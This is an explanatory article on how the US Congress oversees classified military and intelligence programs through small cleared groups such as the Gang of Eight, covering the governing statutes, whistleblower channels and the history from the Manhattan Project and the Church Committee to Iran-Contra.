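# Oversight of classified military and intelligence programs by small cleared legislative groups

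## Who in Congress may be told about secret programs, and what the law requires

Legislatures oversee secret military and intelligence work through a small number of members who are allowed to know about it. They can supervise most other government work in the open, where committees hold hearings, reporters attend, and people harmed by a program can complain. A classified program offers few of these openings, because the people who might object do not know it exists. Since the late 1970s, the United States Congress has shared the secrets with a few of its 535 voting members, and the rest rely on them. This arrangement covers a good deal of spending. For fiscal year 2027, the administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the main intelligence budget, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act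 for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The breakdown is in a classified annex.

Two committees handle most congressional oversight of intelligence: the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1976, and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence, created in 1977. Congress set them up after its investigators documented a pattern of misconduct by the intelligence agencies. The defense committees oversee secret military programs, including weapons programs. These committees are the armed services and appropriations committees of each house, along with the defense subcommittees of the appropriations committees. Members of Congress have access to secrets because of their office, while their staff need security clearances.

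Two smaller groups are nicknamed the Gang of Eight and the Gang of Four. The Gang of Eight consists of the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The Gang of Four is the same group without the party leaders.

### The general duty and its qualification

Section 3091 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, *General congressional oversight provisions*, requires the president to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant ones that an agency has planned but not begun. (The phrase goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.) The president must also promptly report any illegal intelligence activity and any steps to correct it. The section provides that these duties do not make the committees' approval a condition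 for starting an activity. Senator Howard Baker pushed for that language in 1980, according to *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, a 2013 report from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress.

A companion section, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions*, requires agency heads to inform the committees, but only "to the extent consistent with due regard for" the protection of sensitive sources and methods or "other exceptionally sensitive matters". The text does not make clear how much an agency may withhold on these grounds. Under Section 3091, however, nothing in the chapter authorizes an official to withhold information on the ground that giving it to the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. When Congress first adopted the qualification in 1980, the Senate committee expected withholding only in "extremely rare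 circumstances", as Rollins and Lange recount in *“Gang of Four” Congressional Intelligence Notifications* (2012), another Congressional Research Service report.

Under a 2017 directive, the agency concerned decides whether an activity is significant enough to report. It then generally has 14 days to notify the committees in writing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023). The 14 days begin only when the agency decides that the activity should be reported, so if it finds nothing significant in its own program, no deadline applies.

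The Gang of Four briefing rests on the "due regard" clause and on older habit. When an agency considers an intelligence collection program too sensitive to share with both full committees, it tells only their four leaders, usually aloud. Rollins and Lange found no basis for the practice in any statute or in either committee's rules, and some critics call it unlawful for that reason. The committees' leaders have generally accepted it. Intelligence chiefs have defended it as a rare exception. Before his confirmation as CIA director, Leon Panetta wrote that it "may be prudent" where disclosure would put lives at risk, and that he would try to agree with the four leaders on when to brief the other members.

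### One covert action, step by step

Covert action has tighter rules. It means activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the US role hidden. The definition excludes intelligence gathering and "traditional" military activities, so separate law governs notice to Congress of lethal military operations.

Suppose the president wants the CIA to sabotage a foreign missile plant and leave no sign of American involvement. Under the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, the president must first determine, in a written finding, that the sabotage is necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency, the president may decide before the finding is written, but someone must record the decision at the time, and the finding must follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot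 approve what has already happened or authorize a breach of the Constitution or any statute. It must list every agency with a significant part in the operation and disclose whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will pay for it or carry it out. No agency may spend money on the operation until the finding exists.

After approving the finding, the president must report it in writing to both intelligence committees as soon as possible and before the operation starts. Ordinarily, the report goes to all members of both committees.

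The president can narrow this group after determining that doing so is essential "to meet extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States". The finding then goes to the Gang of Eight and any other congressional leaders the president chooses to add. The statute does not assign anyone to check that determination. The nearest thing to a definition of these circumstances is a 1991 statement by House and Senate negotiators, which was never written into the statute. The negotiators had in mind operations "of such extraordinary sensitivity or risk to life" that as few people as possible should know about them. They also expected the executive branch to limit knowledge just as tightly among its own officials.

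The president may also tell no one in Congress beforehand, but must then "fully inform" the committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase the two branches have long fought over, and explain why there was no prior notice. Oddly, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, a president who skips prior notice must give the later account to the full committees and apparently cannot limit it to the eight.

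Many of the current detailed requirements date from the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2010. In 2009 the House committee voted to remove the Gang of Eight provision and let the committees decide how to limit briefings. The White House threatened a veto, the House gave way, and Congress passed the Senate's milder changes.

A president who limits notice must now give the reasons in writing. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all members of the intelligence committees or submit a new statement of why the limit must continue, which starts another 180-day period. The U.S. Code clearly directs that statement to the same eight leaders, although the 2013 research report has it going to every committee member. The president must tell the other members that a limited notification has taken place and give them a "general description" of it, as far as the reasons for secrecy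 allow. The president must keep a record of which legislators received the finding and on what date. The act also tightened the rule on changes to an operation already under way. The president must give written notice of any significant change, and must consider six factors in judging significance, including the risk of loss of life, the money involved and the likely damage to diplomatic relations.

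How effective these changes are depends on the executive's good faith. A president can renew the limit every 180 days indefinitely, and a "general description" could be a page or a sentence. Even so, the rest of the committee now learns there is something to ask about, which the earlier law did not guarantee.

### Special access programs and their counterparts

Secret military programs are handled separately. A special access program is a classified program with tighter limits on access than its classification level alone would impose. The Defense Department acknowledges some of these programs and keeps only their details secret. Others are unacknowledged, meaning that their existence is also secret. Waived programs are unacknowledged programs about which Congress receives less than the normal report.

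Section 119 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Special access programs*, sets the rules for informing Congress. By March 1 each year, the secretary of defense must send the defense committees a report with the total amount requested and, for each program, a brief description, the main milestones, the cost so far and the estimated cost for the years ahead. A separate report, due by February 1, must justify the special status of new programs and identify existing programs with similar technology or a similar mission. No program may start until 30 days after the defense committees receive notice of it.

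The secretary may omit information from these reports, case by case, after determining that including it would harm national security. The secretary then gives the omitted information and the justification to the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, at most twelve legislators counting the subcommittees. The waiver covers only the contents of the reports, not the 30-day notice, so on paper the full defense committees should learn that even a waived program is about to begin. But the section does not specify what the notice must contain, and a code name alone would tell them very little.

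Intelligence agencies have their own equivalents, called controlled access programs, whose rules are newer and in some respects stricter. Since 2022, an agency head must notify the intelligence committees, the two appropriations committees and the four party leaders before establishing a controlled access program or a compartment within one. The Director of National Intelligence must brief them on every such program at least twice a year, and agencies must list their active and closed compartments each year. In December 2024, Congress barred spending on new programs without that notice. It also barred agencies from moving a capability out of a controlled access program, for instance into a special access program, without notice, with exceptions for urgent counterintelligence problems and reorganizations. These rules, which are also in the U.S. Code, make it harder to change which legislators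 hear about a program by changing its legal category.

The same 2022 act covered secret government programs outside the Defense Department, the nuclear weapons agency, the intelligence agencies and other departments that already had reporting rules. The U.S. Code section *Congressional oversight of sensitive programs not covered by other provisions of law* requires notice of these programs to the four party leaders, with the same 30-day wait and no spending before a briefing. It doesn't require notice to any committee, so oversight falls to these four leaders, who are among the busiest people in Congress.

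On staff the statutes are nearly silent, so the last column of the table mostly describes practice.

| Activity | Who learns of it | When | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intelligence activity | Both intelligence committees | Generally within 14 days of the agency deciding to report it | Cleared committee staff normally attend |
| Very sensitive collection | Gang of Four, by custom | No fixed time | Sometimes one or two senior aides |
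| Covert action | Both intelligence committees | In writing, before it starts | Cleared committee staff normally attend |
| Covert action with limited notice | Gang of Eight; a general description for other committee members | Before it starts; review of the limit every 180 days | No rule in the statute; members have complained of having no counsel |
| Covert action without prior notice | Both intelligence committees | Afterwards, "in a timely fashion", with reasons | No rule in the statute |
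| Special access program | Defense committees | 30 days before it starts, then yearly | Cleared staff with access to the program |
| Waived program | Notice to the defense committees; withheld details only to their chairs and senior minority members | 30 days before it starts; details when the secretary waives them from a report | No rule in the statute |
| Controlled access program | Intelligence and appropriations committees, four party leaders | Before it begins, then twice a year | No rule in the statute |

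### What an overseer who objects can do

If one of the eight hears about the missile plant and thinks the plan reckless, she cannot veto it. The easiest option is to object privately, in the briefing or in a letter to the president, and this sometimes works. Peter Hoekstra, then the senior Republican on the House committee, told *The Hill* in 2009 that he had at least once complained to President George W. Bush and got a policy changed. He was impatient with colleagues who claimed that they had been powerless. But a private objection is not binding and leaves no public record, and it is hard to write a good one alone. Representative Jane Harman complained to Bush in 2006 that members in these briefings "cannot take notes, seek the advice of their counsel" or discuss the matter with committee colleagues. Silvestre Reyes, a former chairman of the House committee, reportedly said that under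 Bush he could not bring lawyers or subject experts into restricted briefings, and that this left the committee unable to do its job.

Most of the stronger remedies need other members' votes, so it matters whether the eight may tell their colleagues. Harman evidently thought they could not. Rollins and Lange concluded that "arguably" no statute restricts what the leaders of the intelligence committees share with their own members, and that apparently none governs cleared staff's access. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress*, discussing a 2009 version of their report, described the ban on sharing as "more a matter of convention than a binding requirement", which is a little firmer than the researchers' own wording.

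The historical record supports the Federation's position, though. Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the 1980 bill on the Senate floor, said that the eight leaders would decide when to inform the full committees. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee at the time, recalled that he and his vice chairman, Barry Goldwater, kept a couple of President Carter's secrets to themselves and passed a couple of others on to the committee. The sponsors of the 1980 law also expected the committees to write procedures for such cases. The Congressional Research Service found no such procedures in the committees' rules, and members who took part attributed the restrictions that do exist to the executive branch's insistence. The custom probably persists because leaders fear that if they share one secret, they will not be told the next. The argument applies only to sharing with the committees, since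 each house has its own rules against disclosing classified information more widely.

A member of Congress who objects to a covert action can try to block its funding if enough colleagues agree. Under the U.S. Code, an agency may not spend money on any intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds. But the CIA generally pays for a new covert action from a contingency reserve that Congress has already filled, so the first real chance to refuse comes when the agency asks for more money, and the operation may be over by then.

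Congress can also forbid a program by law, but the bill has to pass both houses and get past a president who presumably supports the program, and an open debate would expose the program. A classified annex partly avoids that exposure, though the bill still has to get through Congress and past the president. In the 2027 intelligence bill, for example, the secret schedule of authorizations would have the full force of law, and any senator may read the annex under the Senate Intelligence Committee's rules.

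The Senate has a procedure for making a secret public against the president's wishes. Senate Resolution 400, which set up the intelligence committee in 1976, allows the committee to vote for disclosure. The president then has five days to object, personally and in writing. If the president objects, the committee can take the matter to the full Senate, which debates it in closed session and then votes. A senator who wants disclosure therefore needs a majority of the committee and then of the full Senate, and has to share the secret with all the other senators to get it. The Senate is not known to have released anything this way over a president's objection. The House intelligence committee used a similar House rule in early 2018 to release a Republican memo on the surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but President Trump did not oppose its release.

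A member of Congress who has been outvoted on a secret program can still speak about it in Congress, because the Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution stops prosecutors and courts from holding members to account for what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel relied on the clause in June 1971, when he read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing he had called at night. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause covered the hearing but not his arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers. The clause also does not stop either house from censuring or expelling a member who reveals secrets, or from taking away a committee seat. The executive branch may well stop briefing a member it no longer trusts, so a member could probably reveal secrets this way only once.

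### How an intelligence employee can reach the committees

Overseers can use these remedies only if they know enough to object. An employee inside the program can supply what a briefing left out, and since 1998 the law has provided a way to do so. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, or a false statement to Congress about one. An employee or contractor takes it to an inspector general, the internal watchdog of an agency or of the intelligence community as a whole. The inspector general has 14 days to judge whether it appears credible, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA*. A credible complaint goes to the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven more days to send it to the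 intelligence committees. An employee whose complaint is not found credible may still approach the committees, but must first obtain instructions from the director, through the inspector general, on how to do so securely.

Both the definition of an urgent concern and the instructions have caused trouble. Justice Department lawyers advised in *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) that the director of national intelligence had no duty to send Congress a complaint about what the president had said to a foreign leader by phone, because the call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. In the intelligence authorization act for 2022, Congress gave inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*.

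The trouble over instructions arose after an intelligence employee filed a complaint about the director herself, Tulsi Gabbard, in May 2025. KRDO reported that the inspector general at the time judged that the matter would be an urgent concern if true but could not determine whether it was credible. The employee chose to go to the committees directly. The complaint reached the Gang of Eight on February 2, 2026, more than eight months after it was filed. In a statement that Michael Martina reported for Reuters, Gabbard told critics that the 21-day limit covers only complaints that an inspector general finds both urgent and credible. She said she learned only on December 4 that she needed to issue instructions, and that she then acted immediately. Her account of the time limit fits the steps above, but it exposes a gap, since the limit does not help an employee who is waiting for instructions.

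The senior Democrats on the two committees, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, disputed that she had done her part. In a February 24 letter, which Warner's office published with *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), they wrote that the employee still had no instructions. They also wrote that her office had cited executive privilege in refusing to give the eight leaders an unredacted copy of the intelligence report behind the complaint. In August 2026, the Senate Intelligence Committee sent the full Senate its bill for fiscal year 2027, which would require inspectors general to give whistleblowers security guidance within seven days of learning that they intend to contact the committees.

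## The atomic bomb, the early CIA and the Church Committee

None of these rules existed during the Second World War, when Congress funded the atomic bomb and almost none of its members knew what the money was for. The Manhattan Project, the army's bomb program, soon needed more money than the president could find without asking Congress. In a December 1942 report, since published by the National Security Archive, the officials directing the project advised him to request at least $315 million early the next year.

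Robert Patterson's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) explains how the War Department got money for the atomic bomb. Patterson, the under secretary, took some from the appropriation for the Corps of Engineers and some from a fund he controlled called "Expediting Production". When these ran short, he and General George Marshall told a House appropriations subcommittee, in closed session and off the record, that the large sums were for a secret project, which they described only in general terms. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Congress unknowingly authorized $800 million for the bomb in 1944.

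A few congressional leaders knew about the bomb project. War Secretary Henry Stimson spoke to House Speaker Sam Rayburn and other leaders about it in 1944. The New York Times podcast *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024) puts the number of lawmakers who knew at seven. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disclosed after the war that the leaders of both houses had helped hide the money in appropriations bills. They told colleagues that the money was for the war effort and could not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

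Other members of Congress tried to find out about the project themselves. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman's committee on waste in war production began asking about a large plant near Pasco, Washington. Stimson telephoned Truman on June 17 and persuaded him to drop the inquiry. By Patterson's account, the committee also decided at one point to visit the plant, and the War Department refused.

Representative Albert Engel was harder to put off. He sat on the military appropriations subcommittee and had heard rumors of waste in the project, which had 120,000 workers. In February 1945 Patterson and Groves met him and two colleagues, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson told them he did not know the nature of the project himself. Engel replied that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. He had some leverage, because Patterson had just asked another appropriations subcommittee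 for more bomb money and the House was about to debate that subcommittee's bill. Patterson advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested that congressional leaders choose four discreet members to tour the two main sites.

Appropriators visited Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site, in 1945, after the army had spent more than $1.2 billion. They could check the kind of thing Engel had asked about, such as whether the houses and roads looked worth the money. They could not learn from a tour whether the factories would produce a working weapon, or whether the country should use one. The arrangement had much in its favor, since the country was at war and the bomb worked. But if the bomb had failed, Congress would have found out only after the money was spent.

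### The CIA subcommittees

John Taber, who chaired the House Appropriations Committee by 1947, still thought too many people knew too much. He complained to Marshall, now secretary of state, that he had had to deal with 26 people in Congress to get money for the CIA's small predecessor. L. Britt Snider recounts this in *The Agency and Hill*, the CIA's history of its relations with Congress. Taber reportedly wanted one person to control the funds.

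Congress created the CIA in 1947 and left its supervision to the four defense committees. Each set up an informal subcommittee, run by the full committee's chairman and senior minority member with a few colleagues they trusted. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee had three members in 1953 and 1954. At first, each subcommittee had one or two aides. The subcommittees usually kept no transcript and had nowhere to store secret papers, so they returned documents to the CIA, along with any notes they had taken.

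The subcommittees that oversaw the CIA rarely met. The Senate Armed Services subcommittee met once in 1951, and its counterpart in Senate Appropriations met once in 1956 and not at all in 1957. In 1958 the two held a single joint budget hearing, at which the senators asked nothing about the CIA's operations, tactics or finances. Meetings became more frequent in the 1960s, and the agency recorded 34 meetings with its four subcommittees in 1965. But the Senate Armed Services group did not meet at all in 1971, the year a senator publicly acknowledged the CIA's secret war in Laos.

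These counts leave out private conversations between the CIA director and the chairmen, where they handled the most sensitive business, often without anyone taking notes. Snider, reviewing David Barrett's *The CIA and Congress*, credited Barrett with showing that the early relationship was "considerably more complicated" than its reputation as a dark age suggests. CIA directors repeatedly asked these overseers for more meetings, partly to head off demands for a stronger committee. Walter Pforzheimer, who handled the agency's dealings with Congress, recalled, "We couldn't get them to sit still and listen."

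Senator Mike Mansfield wanted a joint committee to oversee the CIA, with its own professional staff, like the one that already oversaw atomic energy. In April 1956 he brought the proposal to the Senate floor with 35 co-sponsors. He asked Leverett Saltonstall, the senior Republican on Armed Services, how often the CIA had refused to answer the subcommittees' questions. Saltonstall said the agency was not reluctant to answer. "It is a question of our reluctance, if you will, to seek information", he explained, on subjects he would personally rather not know about. Mansfield told the Senate that this answer summed up the whole matter.

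The chairmen disagreed. Richard Russell, who ran the Armed Services Committee, said the director had never failed to answer a question, including some about activities that would chill the marrow. Carl Hayden, who ran the CIA subcommittee in Appropriations, had already filed a dissent, quoted in the CIA's *Watchdog Committee Question*, rejecting the claim that Congress had little control over the agency's spending. The Senate rejected Mansfield's proposal, 59 to 27. Russell may well have been right that the director answered every question, but this did not amount to much scrutiny if the overseers asked few.

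Fuller briefings did not necessarily improve oversight either. Early in 1961, CIA director Allen Dulles told two House subcommittees about the plan to land armed Cuban exiles in Cuba. The second subcommittee heard it in some detail and, according to a CIA memo, "seemed satisfied". Of the members of Congress known to have heard about the plan in advance, only Senator William Fulbright, whom President Kennedy had told separately, is recorded as objecting. After the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed in April, the overseers' public criticism was restrained.

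The informal system kept secrets. Snider found almost no trace of leaks from the subcommittees in the early years, and he argues that only chairmen this powerful could have secured such rapid growth in the young agency's funding. But the overseers never learned enough about the CIA to catch abuses or to defend the agency later.

### How the system broke

In March 1971, burglars took files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent copies to newspapers. The files led to the exposure of COINTELPRO, the bureau's secret effort to disrupt domestic political groups. Some members of Congress already knew about parts of it. From 1958 the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, had been telling a House appropriations subcommittee how his informants stirred up quarrels inside the Communist Party. In 1962 he described getting halls to cancel the party's bookings and planting awkward questions with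 friendly reporters, and in 1966 he said he had extended the program to the Ku Klux Klan.

The final report of the Senate's Church Committee later found that Hoover had apparently told these appropriators more than he told the Justice Department or the White House. One of his aides said they made "no critical comment". In a 1971 television interview, the subcommittee's chairman, John Rooney, said the FBI had given him information about Martin Luther King Jr. from wiretaps or other sources, and replied "Why not?" when asked whether that was proper.

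In 1973 the CIA's new director, James Schlesinger, discovered that the agency had helped one of the men involved in the Watergate scandal, and he ordered his staff to report anything else in its past that might cause trouble. The resulting 693-page compilation, which became known as the "Family Jewels", covered mail opening, surveillance of Americans, drug experiments on unwitting people and plans to kill Fidel Castro. William Colby, who was about to replace Schlesinger, told two senators and two representatives about it. Three of them accepted his assurance that the activities were over. Only Lucien Nedzi, who chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee on the CIA, asked to read it, and he took no further action. Nedzi was an unusually diligent overseer, but he had no precedent for what to do with such a document, and that year he called the scope of real congressional oversight "unformed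 and uncertain".

A separate leak led to the first law on covert action. In April 1974 Colby told Nedzi's subcommittee in closed session how the CIA had tried to keep Salvador Allende from winning the presidency of Chile in 1970. Representative Michael Harrington, who was not on the subcommittee, read the transcript under a House rule that let any member do so and, by Snider's account, leaked its substance. In the uproar that followed, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which introduced the presidential finding and required presidents to report each covert action to six committees, the armed services, appropriations and foreign affairs committees of each house.

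Senator John Stennis, who had succeeded Russell at Armed Services, tried to strip the amendment out and failed. He held the older view that if you are going to have an intelligence agency, you protect it and, as he had put it, "shut your eyes some and take what is coming". The Nation's *How the Powerful Derail Accountability* quotes the remark and counts some four hundred failed bills to improve intelligence oversight between 1947 and 1974.

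Both houses had already passed Hughes-Ryan when Seymour Hersh published his report in the New York Times on December 22, 1974. He described a large CIA operation against the antiwar movement, with files on as many as 10,000 Americans, and revealed that the compilation existed. President Gerald Ford signed the amendment eight days later. The Senate's CIA subcommittees called Colby to a joint hearing and published the transcript, but they had kept too few records to show what they had done for 27 years. Snider writes that the subcommittees "had known nothing of these activities". That is too kind to their leaders, since Snider also reports that Colby had told four senior members about the compilation in 1973.

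### The Church Committee's investigation

On January 27, 1975, the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up a select committee under Frank Church of Idaho, and kept the leaders of the CIA subcommittees off it. Earlier overseers had called in the CIA director and listened to him, but Church's committee had subpoena power and a large staff, who read agency files and questioned the people who had run the programs. Over 15 months it conducted more than 800 interviews and held 126 formal hearings. William Colby, the CIA director, cooperated more than some of his colleagues wanted because he believed that stonewalling would fail. The committee still had to fight for many documents, and it did not look in depth at the CIA's spying abroad or its analysis.

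The committee published its findings on assassination first, over Ford's objections. It examined plots involving Castro, Patrice Lumumba of the Congo, Rafael Trujillo of the Dominican Republic, Ngo Dinh Diem of South Vietnam and General René Schneider of Chile. It found at least eight CIA plots against Castro between 1960 and 1965, some using members of organized crime. The committee concluded that no foreign leader had died as a result of a plot that American officials began.

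Between 1952 and 1973, the CIA ran mail programs in four American cities, copying names and addresses from envelopes and opening some of the letters. The largest, HTLINGUAL, dealt mainly with mail to and from the Soviet Union. The Church Committee reported that the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. Senior postal officials had agreed to let the CIA record addresses, but only one inspector, a former CIA officer, clearly knew it was opening the mail, according to the CIA's *Evolution of Surveillance Policies*. J. Edward Day, a postmaster general under Kennedy, testified that when the CIA offered to tell him a secret, he said he would rather not know. Saltonstall had said much the same on the Senate floor.

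The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had two programs that collected information about Americans. Under SHAMROCK, three telegraph companies gave it copies of millions of international telegrams over three decades. The Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021) notes that the NSA passed material from the telegrams to other agencies. Under MINARET, the NSA searched its intercepts for names on watch lists. Other agencies supplied the names, many of which belonged to antiwar and civil rights activists. According to the NSA director's testimony, the lists held about 1,650 American names between 1967 and 1973, about 450 of them from drug investigations.

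The Church Committee found in its final report that the intelligence agencies had generally responded to direction from the executive branch. It rejected Church's comparison, made early in the inquiry, of the CIA to a rogue elephant, and blamed presidents and attorneys general for giving broad orders and setting no limits.

The Church Committee also criticized Congress for passing almost no rules on domestic intelligence, and found that some legislators had pressed the agencies to go further. In 1966 the chairman of a Senate subcommittee that was supposed to be investigating electronic surveillance promised the FBI he would not embarrass it, according to a bureau memo, and agreed not to call its officials as witnesses. Congressional committees did not always know what the agencies were doing, the Church Committee wrote, but "they could have asked". It thought many abuses might not have happened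 if they had. It also found that agencies had ended many illegal or abusive programs only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to. The evidence on the FBI is more troubling than the remark suggests, because Rooney's subcommittee had received the information without asking and did nothing with it.

### The permanent committees and the 1980 bargain

Church considered a permanent intelligence committee the most important of his committee's recommendations. The Senate created one on May 19, 1976, by 72 votes to 22, and designed it to avoid the faults of the old subcommittees. Its leaders could not also lead a major standing committee, so they would have time for the work. Its 15 members would leave after eight years so that they would not grow too close to the agencies. Within two years it had a staff of 50.

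The House took longer because its own investigation had gone badly. It first chose Nedzi to lead the investigation, but in June 1975 the Times revealed that he had known about the Family Jewels, and he gave up the post. His successor, Otis Pike, fought the administration over documents, and in January 1976 the full House voted to suppress his committee's report, which then leaked to the *Village Voice*. The House created its permanent committee only in July 1977, by 227 votes to 171. Some liberal Democrats voted no because they saw it as a return to the days when a select few oversaw intelligence in secret. They had a point, but the group was now larger. Before 1975, only ten or twelve members of Congress had access to CIA information at any one time, while the two new committees had 28 members between them and full-time staff.

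Hughes-Ryan still required reports to its six committees, so the two new intelligence committees brought the number hearing about covert action to eight. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut that number to two, which the Carter administration badly wanted. In return, the act wrote into law the duty to keep both committees informed and required agencies to hand over documents the committees requested. The defense and foreign affairs committees lost their right to be notified, though each intelligence committee had to include some of their members.

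The Gang of Eight exception came out of the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in April 1980. President Jimmy Carter told neither committee beforehand because he feared a leak. Most members accepted his reasons, but Bayh, the Senate committee's chairman, worried that the decision showed distrust. He suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, so that "at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". Supporters also expected the eight leaders to advise the president and share the burden of a hard decision.

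Critics of the exception contend that presidents have overused it. The Congressional Research Service collected their arguments in 2013. They say the executive branch has at times told the eight members about a program without letting them approve or reject it, and has given them too little information to judge it. The Service could not determine how often presidents had kept to the law's limits, because the record was unclear. Bayh's argument is good if the president would otherwise have told no members, but weaker if he would have told both committees, and the 1980 act left that choice largely to him.

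## Iran-Contra and the law on notifying Congress of covert action

In December 1981, 14 months after the 1980 act took effect, President Ronald Reagan authorized a covert war in Nicaragua. His finding allowed the CIA to support the contras, rebels fighting the left-wing Sandinista government. Officials told Congress that the aim was to stop Nicaragua from arming guerrillas in El Salvador, but some contra leaders said openly that they meant to overthrow the Sandinistas.

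Edward Boland, who chaired the House intelligence committee, responded with the first Boland Amendment, which became law in December 1982 and barred the CIA and the Defense Department from supporting any group "for the purpose of overthrowing the Government of Nicaragua". Because the ban covered only support given for that purpose, the administration could keep funding the contras as long as it claimed a different one.

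The Senate Intelligence Committee pressed harder on the program's purpose, according to its own *Report of the Select Committee on Intelligence, United States Senate* (1984). Senator Patrick Leahy visited Central America in January 1983 and found that the program was growing beyond what the committee had understood and that officials disagreed about its goals. In May the committee refused to approve more money until the president set out his objectives in a new finding. William Casey, the CIA director, brought a draft in August. Members thought it was too broad, and the administration revised it. After seeing the signed version in September, the committee voted almost unanimously for the funds. The House had voted to end the program, so the two chambers compromised on a limit of $24 million for the year. The committee could not veto the covert war, but it had real influence over it for a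 few months because the president needed the committee to approve funding.

### The harbor mining

In early January 1984 the CIA began mining Nicaragua's harbors. It told the House committee about the mining on January 31. Robert Simmons, the Senate committee's staff director, told The New York Times (1984) that he had asked in late January for a briefing in early February, and that the CIA had postponed it twice. Casey met with the Senate committee for two hours on March 8 and mentioned the mining in a single sentence, which Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, the committee's vice chairman, called "singularly obscure". Casey said much the same on March 13.

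In April, Barry Goldwater, now the committee's chairman, was on the Senate floor defending a request for another $21 million for the contras when a member of his own committee charged that the president had approved the mining. Goldwater denied it, but the next day he found out that Reagan had approved it in writing. In a letter to Casey dated April 9, he called the mining an act of war and told him that "this is no way to run a railroad". He asked how senators could back a foreign policy when they did not know what the president was doing. He was angrier still because his counterpart in the House had known. The press soon printed the letter, and the CIA later released it as *Goldwater Writes CIA Director Scorching Letter* (1984).

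On April 10 the Senate voted 84 to 12 for a resolution against spending any money on the mining. Two days later Casey assured CIA employees that the agency had met every legal requirement, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, told an audience at the Naval Academy that the oversight committees had heard every important detail. Moynihan announced that he would resign as vice chairman. On April 26 Casey met the committee, apologized "profoundly" and admitted that he had not adequately informed it. Moynihan then stayed on. One member, Jake Garn, never agreed that Casey had failed to notify the committee.

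The dispute was over what counted as a new activity. The president had already reported the Nicaragua program, so the CIA could treat the mining as one more step in it. On June 6, with Reagan's approval, Casey signed an agreement requiring separate advance notice of any step within an existing program that was important in itself, for instance because it was politically sensitive, involved American personnel or required the president's approval. He also promised a yearly briefing on every covert action. It soon became clear that delays could still leave the committee uninformed until an operation had begun, and Casey had to agree to specific time limits as well. In October the committee learned from press reports that the CIA had produced a manual for the contras with passages that could be read as a call for assassination.

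Otis Pike, who had led the House investigation in 1975, thought the quarrel over briefings hardly mattered. In a commentary summarized by the WPA Film Library, he argued that the House committee had received a proper briefing and the Senate committee a dubious one, but that only leaks stopped the mining. The House committee had indeed known about it for more than two months. Still, Pike was a little hard on the committee. The House had already voted to end the whole program but needed the Senate's agreement, and most senators did not know about the mining.

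### The contra network and the denials

The contras lost their support in Congress because of the mining. On October 12, 1984, Reagan signed a second and much stricter Boland Amendment. For the next fiscal year, it barred the CIA, the Defense Department and "any other agency or entity involved in intelligence activities" from spending money to support military operations in Nicaragua, directly or indirectly.

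By then McFarlane had found another source of money. U.S. Congress' *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988) describes how Saudi Arabia agreed, around May 1984, to give the contras $1 million a month. At a White House meeting on June 25, Secretary of State George Shultz passed on a warning that acting as a conduit for foreign money would be an "impeachable offense". McFarlane attended but did not mention the Saudi gift. The intelligence committees first heard of it in 1987.

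Reagan had told his aides to keep the contras together "body and soul". Because the CIA was barred from helping, the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, took on the job, particularly Oliver North, a Marine lieutenant colonel. North recruited Richard Secord, a retired air force general, who set up a private network called the Enterprise, with its own airplanes, airfield, ship and Swiss bank accounts. Between June 1984 and early 1986, the president and his advisers secretly raised $34 million for the contras from other countries, and private donors gave another $2.7 million.

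The Enterprise needed no money from Congress, so the overseers lost their strongest power, withholding funds, which they had used to shape the 1983 finding. There was also no finding to report. North and his superior John Poindexter later testified that they had not thought the second Boland Amendment applied to the council's staff. McFarlane, their former superior, said this view surprised him. If North and Poindexter had been confident of their view, they could have defended it to Congress, but they and McFarlane told Congress that there was no such operation.

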